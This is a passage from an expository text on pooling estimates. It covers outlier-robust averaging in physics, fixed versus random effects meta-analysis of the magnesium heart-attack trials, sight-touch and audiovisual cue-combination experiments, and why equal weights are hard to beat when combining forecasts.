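| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Medicine does about as well as particle physics by this measure, even though trials sometimes disagree because of real differences between them. The largest disagreement in Bailey's medical data is about fevers after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. He attributes it to differences in the study populations and in how researchers defined minor side effects.

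In the comparisons between laboratories, several teams measure the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. They often disagree, which suggests that expectations can make other measurements look more consistent than they should. Bailey also finds that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time. Physicists may look harder for mistakes when a result is surprising, or they may share methods and therefore errors. In either case, passing a consistency test is weaker evidence for the constraint than it appears.

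These large disagreements are also a problem for inverse-variance weights. An experiment that overlooks a source of error reports a smaller standard error and receives more weight because of it. Trassinelli and Maxton therefore treat each stated error as the smallest that the true error could be. Their method gives measurements far from the rest much less influence. They tested it on simulated data with a true value of 1, to which they added one outlier at 1.5 with an error bar a third the size of the others:

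| Method | Consistent data | With the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.015 ± 0.022 | 1.166 ± 0.019 |
| Weighted average with scale factor | 1.015 ± 0.025 | 1.166 ± 0.054 |
| Stated errors treated as minimums | 1.013 ± 0.047 | 1.018 ± 0.047 |

With the outlier, the ordinary average is almost nine of its own standard errors from the truth. The scale factor reduces this to three by enlarging the standard error, but the estimate is still wrong by the same amount. The third method nearly removes the bias, but its error bar is about twice as wide as necessary when the data are consistent.

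Trassinelli and Maxton also applied their method to the measurements of Newton's gravitational constant available for the official 1998 value. In the usual units, the weighted average was 6.6827 ± 0.0003 before scaling, with a scale factor of 23.6. Their method gave 6.6736 ± 0.0008. Physicists now recommend 6.6743, so the weighted average was wrong by about 28 of its unscaled standard errors, and their estimate was wrong by about one of its own.

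### One effect or many

Medical researchers have two main models for pooling trials. The common-effect model, which many papers call the fixed-effect model, assumes that every trial has the same true effect θ. Trial i's estimate is θ plus a random error with variance σᵢ², and the best weights are the inverse-variance weights, 1/σᵢ².

The random-effects model assumes that the true effects vary around an average of θ with a standard deviation of τ, the heterogeneity. Trial i differs from θ because of both its own random error and the real variation between trials, so the variance of its result is σᵢ² + τ². The best weights become

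wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

This is a soft constraint, because the trials themselves determine the estimate of τ. As τ grows, it dominates the σᵢ² in every denominator and the weights become nearly equal. Suppose one trial has a standard error of 0.1 and another has 0.5. With no heterogeneity (τ = 0), the first gets 25 times as much weight as the second. With τ = 0.5 it gets 1.9 times as much, and with τ = 2 only 1.06 times. A huge trial estimates its own effect very precisely, but if effects vary widely, it is still only one example of them.

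The scale factor, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. This makes little difference for the W's width, where the three errors are similar. A random-effects calculation gives 2.142 ± 0.057 GeV, and the scale factor gives 2.137 ± 0.054 GeV. The choice of method matters much more when one study is far larger than the rest.

### Magnesium for heart attacks

In the 1980s, several small trials tested whether magnesium injections could save the lives of people who had just had a heart attack. Koon Teo and colleagues pooled seven of them in 1991. In those seven trials, 25 of the 657 patients who received magnesium died, compared with 53 of the 644 who did not receive it. A larger trial called LIMIT-2 then reported 90 deaths among 1,159 patients with magnesium and 118 among 1,157 without it.

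The ISIS-4 trial, published in 1995, covered 58,050 patients. In the trial, 2,216 of the 29,011 patients who received magnesium died, and 2,103 of the 29,039 who did not receive it died. Magnesium had no apparent benefit and may have done slight harm.

Analysts usually pool such results using odds ratios. The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, and the odds ratio is the odds with magnesium divided by the odds without it. An odds ratio of 0.5 means magnesium halves the odds, and 1 means it has no effect. The calculation uses the logarithms of the odds ratios because errors in the logarithms are closer to a bell curve than errors in the ratios themselves.

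The next table shows the pooled results of ISIS-4, LIMIT-2 and 14 smaller trials for different values of τ. The value 0.47 is estimated from the trials by a standard method that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986.

| Heterogeneity τ | Weight of ISIS-4 | Weight of LIMIT-2 | Weight of 14 smaller trials | Pooled odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common effect) | 93% | 4% | 3% | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.08) |
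| 0.1 | 60% | 21% | 18% | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.95) |
| 0.2 | 37% | 25% | 39% | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.83) |
| 0.47 (estimated) | 17% | 16% | 67% | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.71) |
| Very large (equal weights) | 6% | 6% | 88% | 0.36 |

Magnesium shows no benefit in the common-effect analysis but halves the odds of death in the random-effects analysis. In the random-effects analysis, 14 trials with 169 deaths between them have about four times the weight of ISIS-4, which had 4,319 deaths. The result favours magnesium more than a common-effect analysis without ISIS-4, which gives an odds ratio of 0.57.

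A consistency test decisively rejects the common-effect model, since S is 47 and would average 15 if the model were true. But the test does not show why the trials disagree. The random-effects model assumes that a trial's true effect is unrelated to the trial's size, but here the two are closely related, since 13 of the 14 smaller trials favour magnesium and the largest trial does not.

Selective publication is one likely reason. Researchers and journals may be less interested in a small trial with a disappointing result, and a small trial must show a very large effect to be statistically significant. At the median standard error of the 14 smaller trials, the odds ratio would have to be below 0.21, compared with 0.94 in ISIS-4. If mainly significant results are published, small trials exaggerate the benefit most. The small trials may also have had weaker safeguards against bias, such as poorer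 methods of randomizing patients.

To see how large this bias must be before inverse-variance weights become the better choice, suppose that τ really is 0.47, that ISIS-4 is unbiased and that the other 15 trials all exaggerate the benefit by the same factor. Without any exaggeration, the random-effects estimate is much better, with a typical error of 0.20 on the logarithmic scale compared with 0.44 for the common-effect estimate. But it gives the 15 trials 83 percent of the weight, so it takes on most of their bias. The two estimates are equally accurate when the bias multiplies the odds ratio by 0.62. The 15 trials' pooled odds ratio is 0.54 times that of ISIS-4, which is beyond that point. However, with so much heterogeneity, a difference this large could also arise without bias.

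Some cardiologists argued that the difference was real. Many ISIS-4 patients received magnesium relatively late, often after clot-dissolving drugs, and supporters thought it had to be given earlier. The MAGIC trial tested this idea by giving 6,213 high-risk patients either magnesium or a placebo early. In the results, published in 2002, 15.3 percent of patients had died with magnesium and 15.2 percent with the placebo. Timing is therefore unlikely to explain the small trials' results.

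Adding MAGIC leaves the common-effect odds ratio at 1.01 and raises the random-effects odds ratio only to 0.66, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.85. The random-effects estimate is still that magnesium cut the odds of death by a third, even though two trials with more than 64,000 patients had found no benefit.

### Choosing between the models

The particle physicists' method does better on the original 16 trials. It keeps the inverse-variance weights and widens the interval by a scale factor of 1.8, which gives an odds ratio of 1.01 with an interval from 0.91 to 1.13. In 2010, Masayuki Henmi and John Copas proposed a related method for medical research that also keeps the common-effect weights, to limit the influence of biased small trials, but calculates uncertainty as if the heterogeneity were real. A simplified version of their method gives an interval from about 0.43 to 2.4. The interval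 is wide because, if effects varied that much, one large trial would be little evidence about the average effect.

The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, a standard guide to pooling medical trials, advises researchers not to choose between the two models based on a test for heterogeneity. Its 2024 edition recommends considering whether small trials give systematically different results from large ones. If they do, both models are problematic, and researchers may present both results, present neither, or check how the results change without the small trials. For magnesium, excluding the 14 smaller trials leaves LIMIT-2, ISIS-4 and MAGIC. The odds ratio is then 1.04 (interval 0.98 to 1.10) under the common-effect model and 0.98 (interval 0.85 to 1.13) under the random-effects model, so neither result is evidence of a benefit.

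## Perception experiments in which the constraint is deliberately broken

The magnesium trials disagreed, but nobody could tell how much of the disagreement was real. In perception experiments, researchers can set the discrepancy themselves. When people look at a cup while holding it, sight and touch give two noisy estimates of its width. Combining them assumes the constraint that both estimates are of the same width, which is almost always true. Researchers can break this constraint by making people see one size and feel another. They can also measure the noise in each sense separately and add more to one of them.

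### Judging height by sight and touch

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four people to judge the height of a virtual bar about 55 millimetres tall. They saw the bar as a pattern of dots in a three-dimensional display and gripped it between thumb and index finger, while motorized devices pushed back as a solid bar would.

Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. Participants saw two bars in turn, or felt two in turn, and chose the taller one. The researchers found how much taller than 55 millimetres a bar had to be for participants to choose it 84 percent of the time. Dividing that difference by √2 gives the standard error of one estimate, because both estimates in the comparison have errors. Touch had a standard error of about 3.3 millimetres. For sight it was 1.6 millimetres with a clear display, rising to 7.8 when they scattered the display's dots in depth.

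If people use inverse-variance weights, these figures predict how they will judge a bar that they both see and feel:

| Display | Sight alone (mm) | Touch alone (mm) | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted combined standard error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| Noisiest | 7.8 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

To measure the weights, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. Suppose a bar is 58 millimetres tall to the eye and 52 to the hand. Participants compare it with bars whose seen and felt heights agree, and the height of the bar that seems equally tall shows how much weight they give each sense. The predicted match is 56.9 millimetres with the clear display and 52.9 with the noisiest one. The participants' matches moved from the seen height towards the felt height as the visual noise increased, much as predicted. Their precision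 when using both senses together was also close to the prediction.

The noise level changed randomly from trial to trial, so participants must have adjusted their weights during the one second that each bar appeared. Ernst and Banks suggest that this needs no explicit calculation of variances. Suppose some neurons respond to seen height and others to felt height, each responding most to a particular value. A clear image produces a narrower peak of activity than a noisy one. Multiplying the visual and tactile patterns gives a peak closer to the narrower of the two, as inverse-variance weighting would.

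As with the islanders, whether combining the estimates is worthwhile depends on the size of the discrepancy. By the break-even rule, if someone wants to know only the seen height, including touch lowers the MSE when the discrepancy is less than one standard error of the difference between the senses. That standard error is 3.7 millimetres with the clear display and 8.5 with the noisiest one. A discrepancy of 6 millimetres therefore makes the combined estimate worse than sight alone with the clear display, but better with the noisiest.

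### Locating sights and sounds

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. Bruns (2019), in *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing*, explains that researchers can produce the same effect with simple flashes and sounds. People hear the sound closer to the flash than it is. One explanation is that vision overrides hearing when the two conflict. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The ventriloquist effect results from near-optimal bimodal integration*, tested whether the effect instead results from the precision of each sense.

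Participants saw brief blobs of light and heard clicks whose apparent position was set by the difference in arrival time between the two ears. They first judged which of two blobs, or which of two clicks, was further to the left. For one participant, the typical error was about 6° for clicks, 1° for the smallest blobs and 20° for the largest, most blurred blobs. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore give sight 97 percent of the weight with the smallest blobs and 8 percent with the largest.

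Alais and Burr then presented a blob and a click together, up to 10° apart, and asked participants to imagine a single ball hitting the screen. With small blobs, the perceived position followed the light. With large blobs, it followed the click, reversing the ventriloquist effect. With medium blobs, it was near the midpoint. The predictions fitted these results closely, even though they came only from measurements of each sense alone.

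Someone who relied on sight in some trials and hearing in others could produce the same average position, and so the same weights, as someone who combined the two signals, but would not become more precise. Alais and Burr therefore also measured precision in six people, using blobs that were about as hard to locate as the clicks. Precision with both senses was better than the average for the separate senses by a factor of 1.425; the predicted factor was 1.414. This is good evidence for the group, but the improvement over the better single sense was statistically clear in only one or two of the six people. At least one participant was also an author, and all had trained extensively on the listening task.

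### Losing the separate estimates

Combining two signals may also discard the information needed to notice that they disagree. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, tested whether people can still use the separate estimates. One test used surface slant, which people can judge from the difference between the two eyes' images and from how the texture changes with distance.

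If these two visual cues have equal weights, a surface with a slant of 30° by both cues has the same weighted average as one with 35° by the first and 25° by the second. If people keep only the average, the two surfaces should look alike. Hillis and colleagues asked participants to pick the odd one out, using any difference they noticed. They found that people lost information about the individual cues when both came from vision, but not when one came from sight and the other from touch.

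Losing the separate cues is like recording 9,900 couples and throwing away the original counts of 10,000 men and 9,000 women, so that nobody can test the assumption of monogamy or undo the correction. A conflict between cues can also be informative, for instance when it shows that a surface's texture is stretched and so gives a misleading slant. Nardini (2010) discusses a hypothesis that children learn to combine their senses late because keeping the senses separate lets each one calibrate the others while the body grows.

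The gain in precision also depends on whether the signals appear to belong together. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that people combine sight and touch almost optimally when both signals come from the same place, but less well when the signals are further apart.

### Inferring a common cause

If a flash and a sound come from one object, their true positions are equal. If they come from different objects, the position of one may reveal nothing about the other. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, model perception as a judgement between these possibilities. The best estimate of the sound's position is then

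p × (estimate assuming one cause) + (1 − p) × (estimate from the sound alone),

where p is the probability of a common cause, given what the person has just seen and heard. The first estimate uses inverse-variance weights. Both estimates also include a mild expectation that objects are straight ahead.

To test the model, the researchers presented flashes and sounds at five positions from 10° left to 10° right, and 19 people reported where they saw the flash and heard the sound. The best-fitting standard errors averaged 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing. Participants responded as if the probability of a common cause, before each trial, was 0.28. This was reasonable, because the researchers chose the two positions independently, so the positions matched in only about a fifth of the paired presentations.

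Suppose that, with these values, someone hears a sound straight ahead and sees a flash 20° to the right. The initial odds of a common cause are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. A gap this large is about five times as likely with two causes as with one, so the odds fall to 0.08 and p is 7 percent. The next table gives the results for other distances:

| Distance between flash and sound, as sensed | Probability of a common cause | Shift in the sound's position if the person assumes one cause | Shift under the common-cause model |
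|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 4.6° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 9.2° | 2.5° |
| 20° | 7% | 18.4° | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.5% | 27.7° | 0.1° |

The model behaves as if people gradually drop the constraint as the evidence against it grows. A soft constraint based on a bell curve would apply the same fraction of the correction at every distance. In this model, the fraction falls so quickly that beyond about 11° the correction itself shrinks, as it does with the plug-in rule.

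The common-cause model explained 97 percent of the variation in the participants' average responses. It also fitted individual responses better than a model that always combined the signals and one that never did. The model that always combined them fitted by far the worst, because it predicted that the flash would shift the perceived location of the sound toward it much more than it did.

Körding and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it shared a cause with a flash. When they reported one cause, they pointed close to the flash. When they reported two, they pointed slightly further from the flash than the sound was. Random error could produce this shift even if the flash did not repel the sound. When error makes a sound seem further from the flash than it is, a person is more likely to report two causes, so the two-cause trials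 contain more errors away from the flash than towards it.

People could produce such results without calculating probabilities, by combining the signals whenever the sensed distance is below a fixed limit, which would be a kind of pre-test. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), a review of this research, describes the change from combining to separating signals as gradual. However, a fixed limit would also produce a gradual change when trials are averaged, because the sensed distance varies randomly from trial to trial. In *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (2025), a fixed-limit model and the common-cause model gave very similar predictions.

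Brain scans provide some evidence that the brain keeps the separate estimates as well as the combined one. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, found that activity in visual and auditory areas reflected separate estimates of location, while activity in part of the parietal cortex reflected a single estimate that assumed one cause. Only a later stage, further forward in the parietal cortex, accounted for uncertainty about whether there was one cause or two.

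### Departures from the best weights

In recent experiments, people usually gain precision by combining their senses, but how close their weights are to the optimum varies between experiments. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, repeated the blob-and-click experiment with 36 people, using preregistered methods. They adjusted the blobs so that each person located them about as precisely as the sounds. Precision with both senses matched the prediction, but participants gave sight significantly more weight than they should have. The excess was statistically clear in 20 of the 36.

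These two results are compatible because a small error in the weights hardly affects precision. Meijer and colleagues designed their experiment to detect weights that differed from the prediction by about 0.06. If the two senses are equally precise, a difference of that size raises the standard error of the combined estimate by only 0.7 percent. Measuring precision is therefore a weak test of whether people use the best weights.

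Measuring the weights has a different problem. Researchers must introduce a conflict between the signals, which may make participants doubt that the signals share a cause. Thirteen participants said they had sometimes noticed separate locations, and seven volunteered that they then reported the visual one. But the excess weight on sight remained among the 23 who had noticed no conflict. Meijer and colleagues suggest that those people may have been unconsciously unsure whether the signals shared a cause, or may have relied on long experience that sight is usually better for judging location.

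People may also misjudge how noisy their senses are. Hong, Xu and colleagues gave 13 people several tasks on the location and timing of flashes and sounds (*Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, 2025). They fitted all of each person's responses together to separate actual noise from the noise level that the person's judgements implied. Participants typically underestimated their uncertainty about where sounds came from. On its own, this would give sounds too much weight, so it can't explain why participants in the 2019 experiment gave them too little.

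In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) created displays of moving dots that made people more confident but less accurate than comparison displays did. For the largest group, half the dots in the first kind of display moved in the main direction and 31 percent moved the opposite way, while in the comparison display 25 percent moved in the main direction and none moved the opposite way. When 99 people judged the direction of a moving sound and tried to ignore the dots, the first kind of display influenced them more. They may not have given it more weight, because in one version of the model that Gao and colleagues tested, the first display produces more extreme signals, which have more influence even if the weight stays the same.

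A further problem arises when a signal looks more precise than it is. In *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* (2023), people located a hidden source from a sound and a cloud of dots. For one type of cloud, the centre was some distance from the source, so even a precise estimate of the centre could be a poor estimate of the source. Participants gave these clouds too much weight.

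The results also vary between tasks. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had people judge the size of a disk held between thumb and index finger. The distance between the fingers gives one estimate, and how the disk's edge indents the skin gives another. People combined the two optimally, rather than relying on the better one or taking a simple average. But in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), people who judged an object's weight by sight and touch did better with both senses than with the better one alone, but fell short of the optimum. Six of the 30 participants did better with one sense than with both, although measurement noise could explain this.

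Two sensory signals about the same thing can give different answers on average even when no experimenter has altered them. Negen, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults*, found that such biases are associated with poorer combination of the signals. If the bias is large enough, keeping the signals separate may be better. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, writes that many other ways of combining signals could count as optimal by some standard, and that experiments rarely distinguish between them.

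### From perception to deliberate reasoning

None of this shows that people can choose good weights when they think about a problem. Ernst and Banks's participants had a second to look at each bar, received no feedback and did not notice the conflicts, so they weren't deciding how far to trust a constraint. They also had a lifetime of practice at using sight and touch together, whereas an anthropologist may combine two surveys of an unfamiliar island only once.

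Körding and colleagues expect people to be close to optimal mainly at tasks that matter in everyday life, for which evolution is likely to have found good solutions. They point out that deliberate reasoning about causes depends more on knowledge than perception does and is open to conscious inspection. Since similar statistical principles can describe both, they suggest that the brain may use similar or even shared mechanisms for them. But their experiments tested only perception, and two processes can follow the same formula without sharing a mechanism. Testing the suggestion requires experiments on deliberate judgement, in which people see the separate estimates and decide how to combine them.

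## Combining forecasts: why equal weights are hard to beat

People who judge a bar's height by sight and touch have had a lifetime to learn how precise each sense is, but someone who combines two economic forecasts usually has only a few dozen past errors from which to estimate each forecast's precision. A quarterly forecast with a ten-year record, for example, has 40.

Unlike the anthropologists' surveys, two forecasts of next year's inflation concern the same number by definition, so the constraint of equal true values holds. Inverse-variance weights would therefore be best if each forecast were right on average and the errors were independent. But forecasters read the same news and miss the same surprises, so their errors are usually correlated.

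Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out how to combine two such forecasts and tested the method on forecasts of airline passenger numbers. If the forecasts have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂ with a correlation of ρ, and the first gets a weight of w, the combination has an MSE of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

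With typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2, the better forecast gets 59 percent of the weight if the errors are independent, 68 percent if their correlation is 0.5 and 92 percent if it is 0.8. Averaging cannot remove errors that the forecasts share, so adding the worse forecast helps less as the correlation rises. The worse forecast's best weight is zero at a correlation of 1.0/1.2 = 0.83. At any other correlation, the best combination has a smaller MSE than either forecast alone.

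### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters don't know σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, so they estimate them from past errors. The resulting weights have often done no better than a simple average. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that researchers have noticed this since Bates and Granger's paper. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson combined many forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. The simple average was among the best methods, along with others that adapted little to past performance. Stock and Watson called this repeated finding the "forecast combination puzzle".

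It is puzzling that equal weights are hard to beat, because the best weights can never do worse. If equal weights were best, the formula for the best weights would give them. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. The formula gives the lowest MSE only if its inputs are correct, and a few dozen past forecast errors give poor estimates of those inputs.

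### Equal weights as a slightly false constraint

For the islanders, equal weights required no assumption about the true values, while inverse-variance weights required the assumption of monogamy. For forecasts of a single event, however, equal weights do impose a constraint, which is that the best weight is exactly one half. This is usually slightly false, but it means the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the weight.

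Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with typical sizes of 1.0 and 1.2. Equal weights give a mean squared error (MSE) of (1.00 + 1.44)/4 = 0.610. The best weights, 0.59 and 0.41, give 0.590. Falsely assuming that the errors are equal in size raises the MSE by 0.020, or about 3 percent.

Estimating the best weight from n past forecasts is a regression problem, and the estimate has a variance of about 0.590/(n × 2.44). Here 2.44 is the variance of the difference between the two errors. If the weight is wrong by some amount, the combined forecast moves by that amount times the difference between the two forecasts. The average effect on the MSE is therefore 2.44 times the variance of the weight, which is 0.590/n. With ten past forecasts, estimation adds 0.059, three times what it could gain. The two methods break even when 0.590/n equals 0.0198, the unrounded cost of equal weights, which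 takes about 30 past forecasts. (If the errors follow a bell curve, the exact cost is 0.590/(n − 2), and the answer is 32.)

As with the assumption of monogamy, assuming equal weights is about as accurate as estimating them when the best weight differs from one half by one standard error of the estimated weight. With 30 past forecasts, the difference and the standard error are both 0.09.

The next table gives the approximate break-even point for other pairs of forecasts.

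| Typical errors | Correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | MSE, equal weights | MSE, best weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.05 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 420 |
| 1.0 and 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 151 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.610 | 0.590 | 30 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.090 | 0.997 | 11 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.813 | 0.692 | 6 |

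Equal weights are hard to beat when two forecasters are about equally good. If one is clearly better, estimating the weights is worthwhile even with a short record, especially if the forecasters' errors are correlated.

Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Elliott and Liao show that such shocks make weights harder to estimate without making them more valuable. If a shock with a variance of 1 affects both forecasts in the example, the MSE rises to 1.610 with equal weights and 1.590 with the best weights. The possible gain is still 0.020, but estimating the weights now adds 1.590/n to the MSE. The break-even point therefore rises from 30 past forecasts to 80, or 20 years of quarterly forecasts.

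### Weights that depend on the estimates themselves

In the cosmic-ray example from Lyons and Chapon, weekly counts of 100 ± 10 and 1 ± 1 have a weighted average of 2 ± 1, because a count that is low by chance also gets a small error bar. One remedy they mention is to recalculate the error bars from the combined value and average again. Both weeks then have the same error bar, so the second round gives the simple average, 50.5.

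*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for such cases. When the weight w is random, the combination of two unbiased estimates y₁ and y₂ has a bias equal to the covariance between w and y₁ − y₂. For two weekly counts weighted by their own error bars, this covariance is about −½, so the result is half a count too low on average. As more weeks are averaged, the bias approaches one count. This bias hardly matters in a year of weekly counts averaging 100, because the standard error is 1.4. After ten years, the standard error is 0.44 and the bias is more than twice as large.

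Forecasters usually calculate weights from past errors rather than from the current forecasts, so this covariance should be small. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, the bias was negligible, and almost all the additional error came from the randomness of the weights.

### Ignoring the correlation

Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlation between forecast errors and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. When the errors are correlated, these weights are wrong on average, but they vary much less from sample to sample. For two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ, ignoring the correlation multiplies the extra mean squared error from estimating the weights by about (1 − ρ)². At a correlation of 0.8, this removes 96 percent of that extra error.

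Claeskens and colleagues tested this advice using a simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other only the value before that. The researchers estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated each simulation a million times. These are some of their results:

| Ratio of the two typical errors | MSE, equal weights | MSE, estimated weights ignoring correlation | MSE, estimated weights allowing for correlation |
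|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.06 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 1.28 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 1.51 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts are about equally good, the full Bates–Granger formula does 3 percent worse than the simple average, while the version that ignores correlation does almost as well as the simple average. When one forecast is much better, both kinds of estimated weights reduce the MSE by about 15 percent.

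Ignoring the correlation also helps in the earlier example with the unforecastable shock. The average weight on the better forecast falls from 0.59 to 0.55, which still gives 80 percent of the possible gain. The break-even point falls from 80 past forecasts to about 30.

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) compared five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that methods that ignored correlations were more successful in that study and in an earlier one.

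### How large the gain can be

Estimation error can explain why equal weights are hard to beat only if the gain from the best weights is also small. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculated how large this gain can be. If all forecasts are equally accurate, no errors are negatively correlated and no best weight is negative, equal weights raise the MSE by at most 11 percent with three forecasts and 25 percent with four.

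The worst case for a simple average of three forecasts is when two have uncorrelated errors and the third adds nothing to them. If each has an error variance of 1, averaging the two useful forecasts gives an MSE of 0.50, and averaging all three gives 0.56. With four forecasts, the worst case is two useful forecasts and two identical ones that add nothing, so the simple average counts the same redundant forecast twice.

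Estimating weights for m forecasts from n past ones raises the MSE by about (m − 1)/n. In these worst cases, estimated weights therefore break even after only 18 past forecasts when three forecasts are combined, and after 12 when four are. But real forecasts are rarely so different. If the two useful forecasts have a correlation of 0.4, the maximum gain for three forecasts falls below 5 percent and the break-even point rises to 42 past forecasts.

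Elliott and Liao repeated the exercise with randomly drawn correlations, and the vast majority of the gains were below 5 percent. With seven forecasts and 100 past observations, nearly all gains were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating the weights. With 200 observations, about 90 percent still were.

In Elliott's worst cases, the best method is a simple average of some of the forecasts. Elliott therefore suggests trying every possible subset and using the one whose average has the lowest past MSE. Elliott and Liao tested this in simulations of the worst cases, with 100 past observations and an unforecastable shock:

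| Number of forecasts | Number worth using | MSE, estimated weights | MSE, simple average of all | MSE, average of the chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.530 | 1.555 | 1.513 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.365 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |

The simple average does badly when only two of eight forecasts are worth using, but it does best when only one of seven should be dropped, because searching for that one adds more error than it removes.

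Another compromise is to move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality, which softens the constraint. In the example with independent errors of 1.0 and 1.2, moving halfway after 30 past forecasts gives an MSE of 0.600, compared with 0.610 for either equal or estimated weights alone. The version that Elliott and Liao tested stayed close to equal weights and improved on them only slightly, even in the worst cases.

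### Why the difference is hard to detect

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) give a different explanation, arguing that the usual tests often fail to detect an advantage for estimated weights even when it exists. In their simulations of two forecasts, they used half of the observations to fit the models and weights and the other half to compare the results. When the best weight was 0.25, the test detected that equal weights were worse in less than half of the simulations at every sample size below 1,000 observations.

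In the example with typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2, even a forecaster who knew the best weights exactly would need about 950 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of showing that those weights beat equal weights. For quarterly forecasts, that is more than 230 years. Estimated weights could therefore be slightly better for decades without anyone being able to show it.

This is compatible with Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimation error makes the two methods perform about equally well, and that the low power of the tests makes it difficult to tell which is better. Smith and Wallis re-examined a study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance".

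Wang and colleagues describe another apparent conflict. Claeskens and colleagues find that estimating the weights adds bias and variability to a combination's measured performance, while a 2022 paper by Ryan Zischke and colleagues proves that it adds neither in large samples. Both can be right, because the effect of estimating the weights shrinks faster than other errors as the sample grows. In the same example, weights estimated from 100 past forecasts add only 0.006 to the MSE, while the MSE measured over another 100 forecasts has a standard error of 0.083.

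Forecasters usually fit each model separately and then choose the weights. Frazier and colleagues instead choose the models' parameters and the weights together, to minimize the error of the combined forecast, so that each model can capture what the others miss. They prove that this beats equal weights except in trivial cases, and find that it removes the puzzle in forecasts of daily US share returns. But it requires refitting the models, so it can't help someone who combines the published forecasts of several banks.

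### When conditions change

The calculations so far assume that each forecaster's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that the two forecasters with errors of 1.0 and 1.2 swap places, perhaps because a recession favours a different model. The weights that were best before the swap now give an MSE of 0.670, compared with 0.610 for equal weights. This loss of 0.060 is three times the original gain of 0.020. Weights based on the past therefore help on average only if the forecasters keep their ranking more than three quarters of the time, even if the person combining the forecasts knew the old best weights exactly.

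One response is to use only recent errors or to give them more influence, as Bates and Granger suggested. Clemen and Winkler (1986) explain that a longer record makes the weights more stable if conditions stay the same, but a shorter one may be better if they change. In the example, a forecaster who used only the latest 20 errors would adapt faster but would not reach the break-even point of 30, even when conditions are stable.

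Sudden changes can also make an apparently useless forecast valuable. If one model already contains all the information in another, the second should get no weight in stable conditions. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) shows that after a sudden shift, the second model may become the better of the two. If nobody can predict which model will forecast best after the next shift, averaging them all can be sensible.

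### When the simple average does badly

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, think that researchers have overstated how reliable the simple average is. In many studies, someone has already removed the poor forecasts, and professional forecasters check their models before publishing. The remaining forecasts are about equally good, which favours equal weights. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because researchers have little reason to draw attention to cases where the simple average fails.

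In their example, one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is the historical average. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome have equal variances, the simple average has an MSE 25 percent higher than the better forecast. This gap remains however long the record becomes, whereas estimated weights would soon shift towards the correct model.

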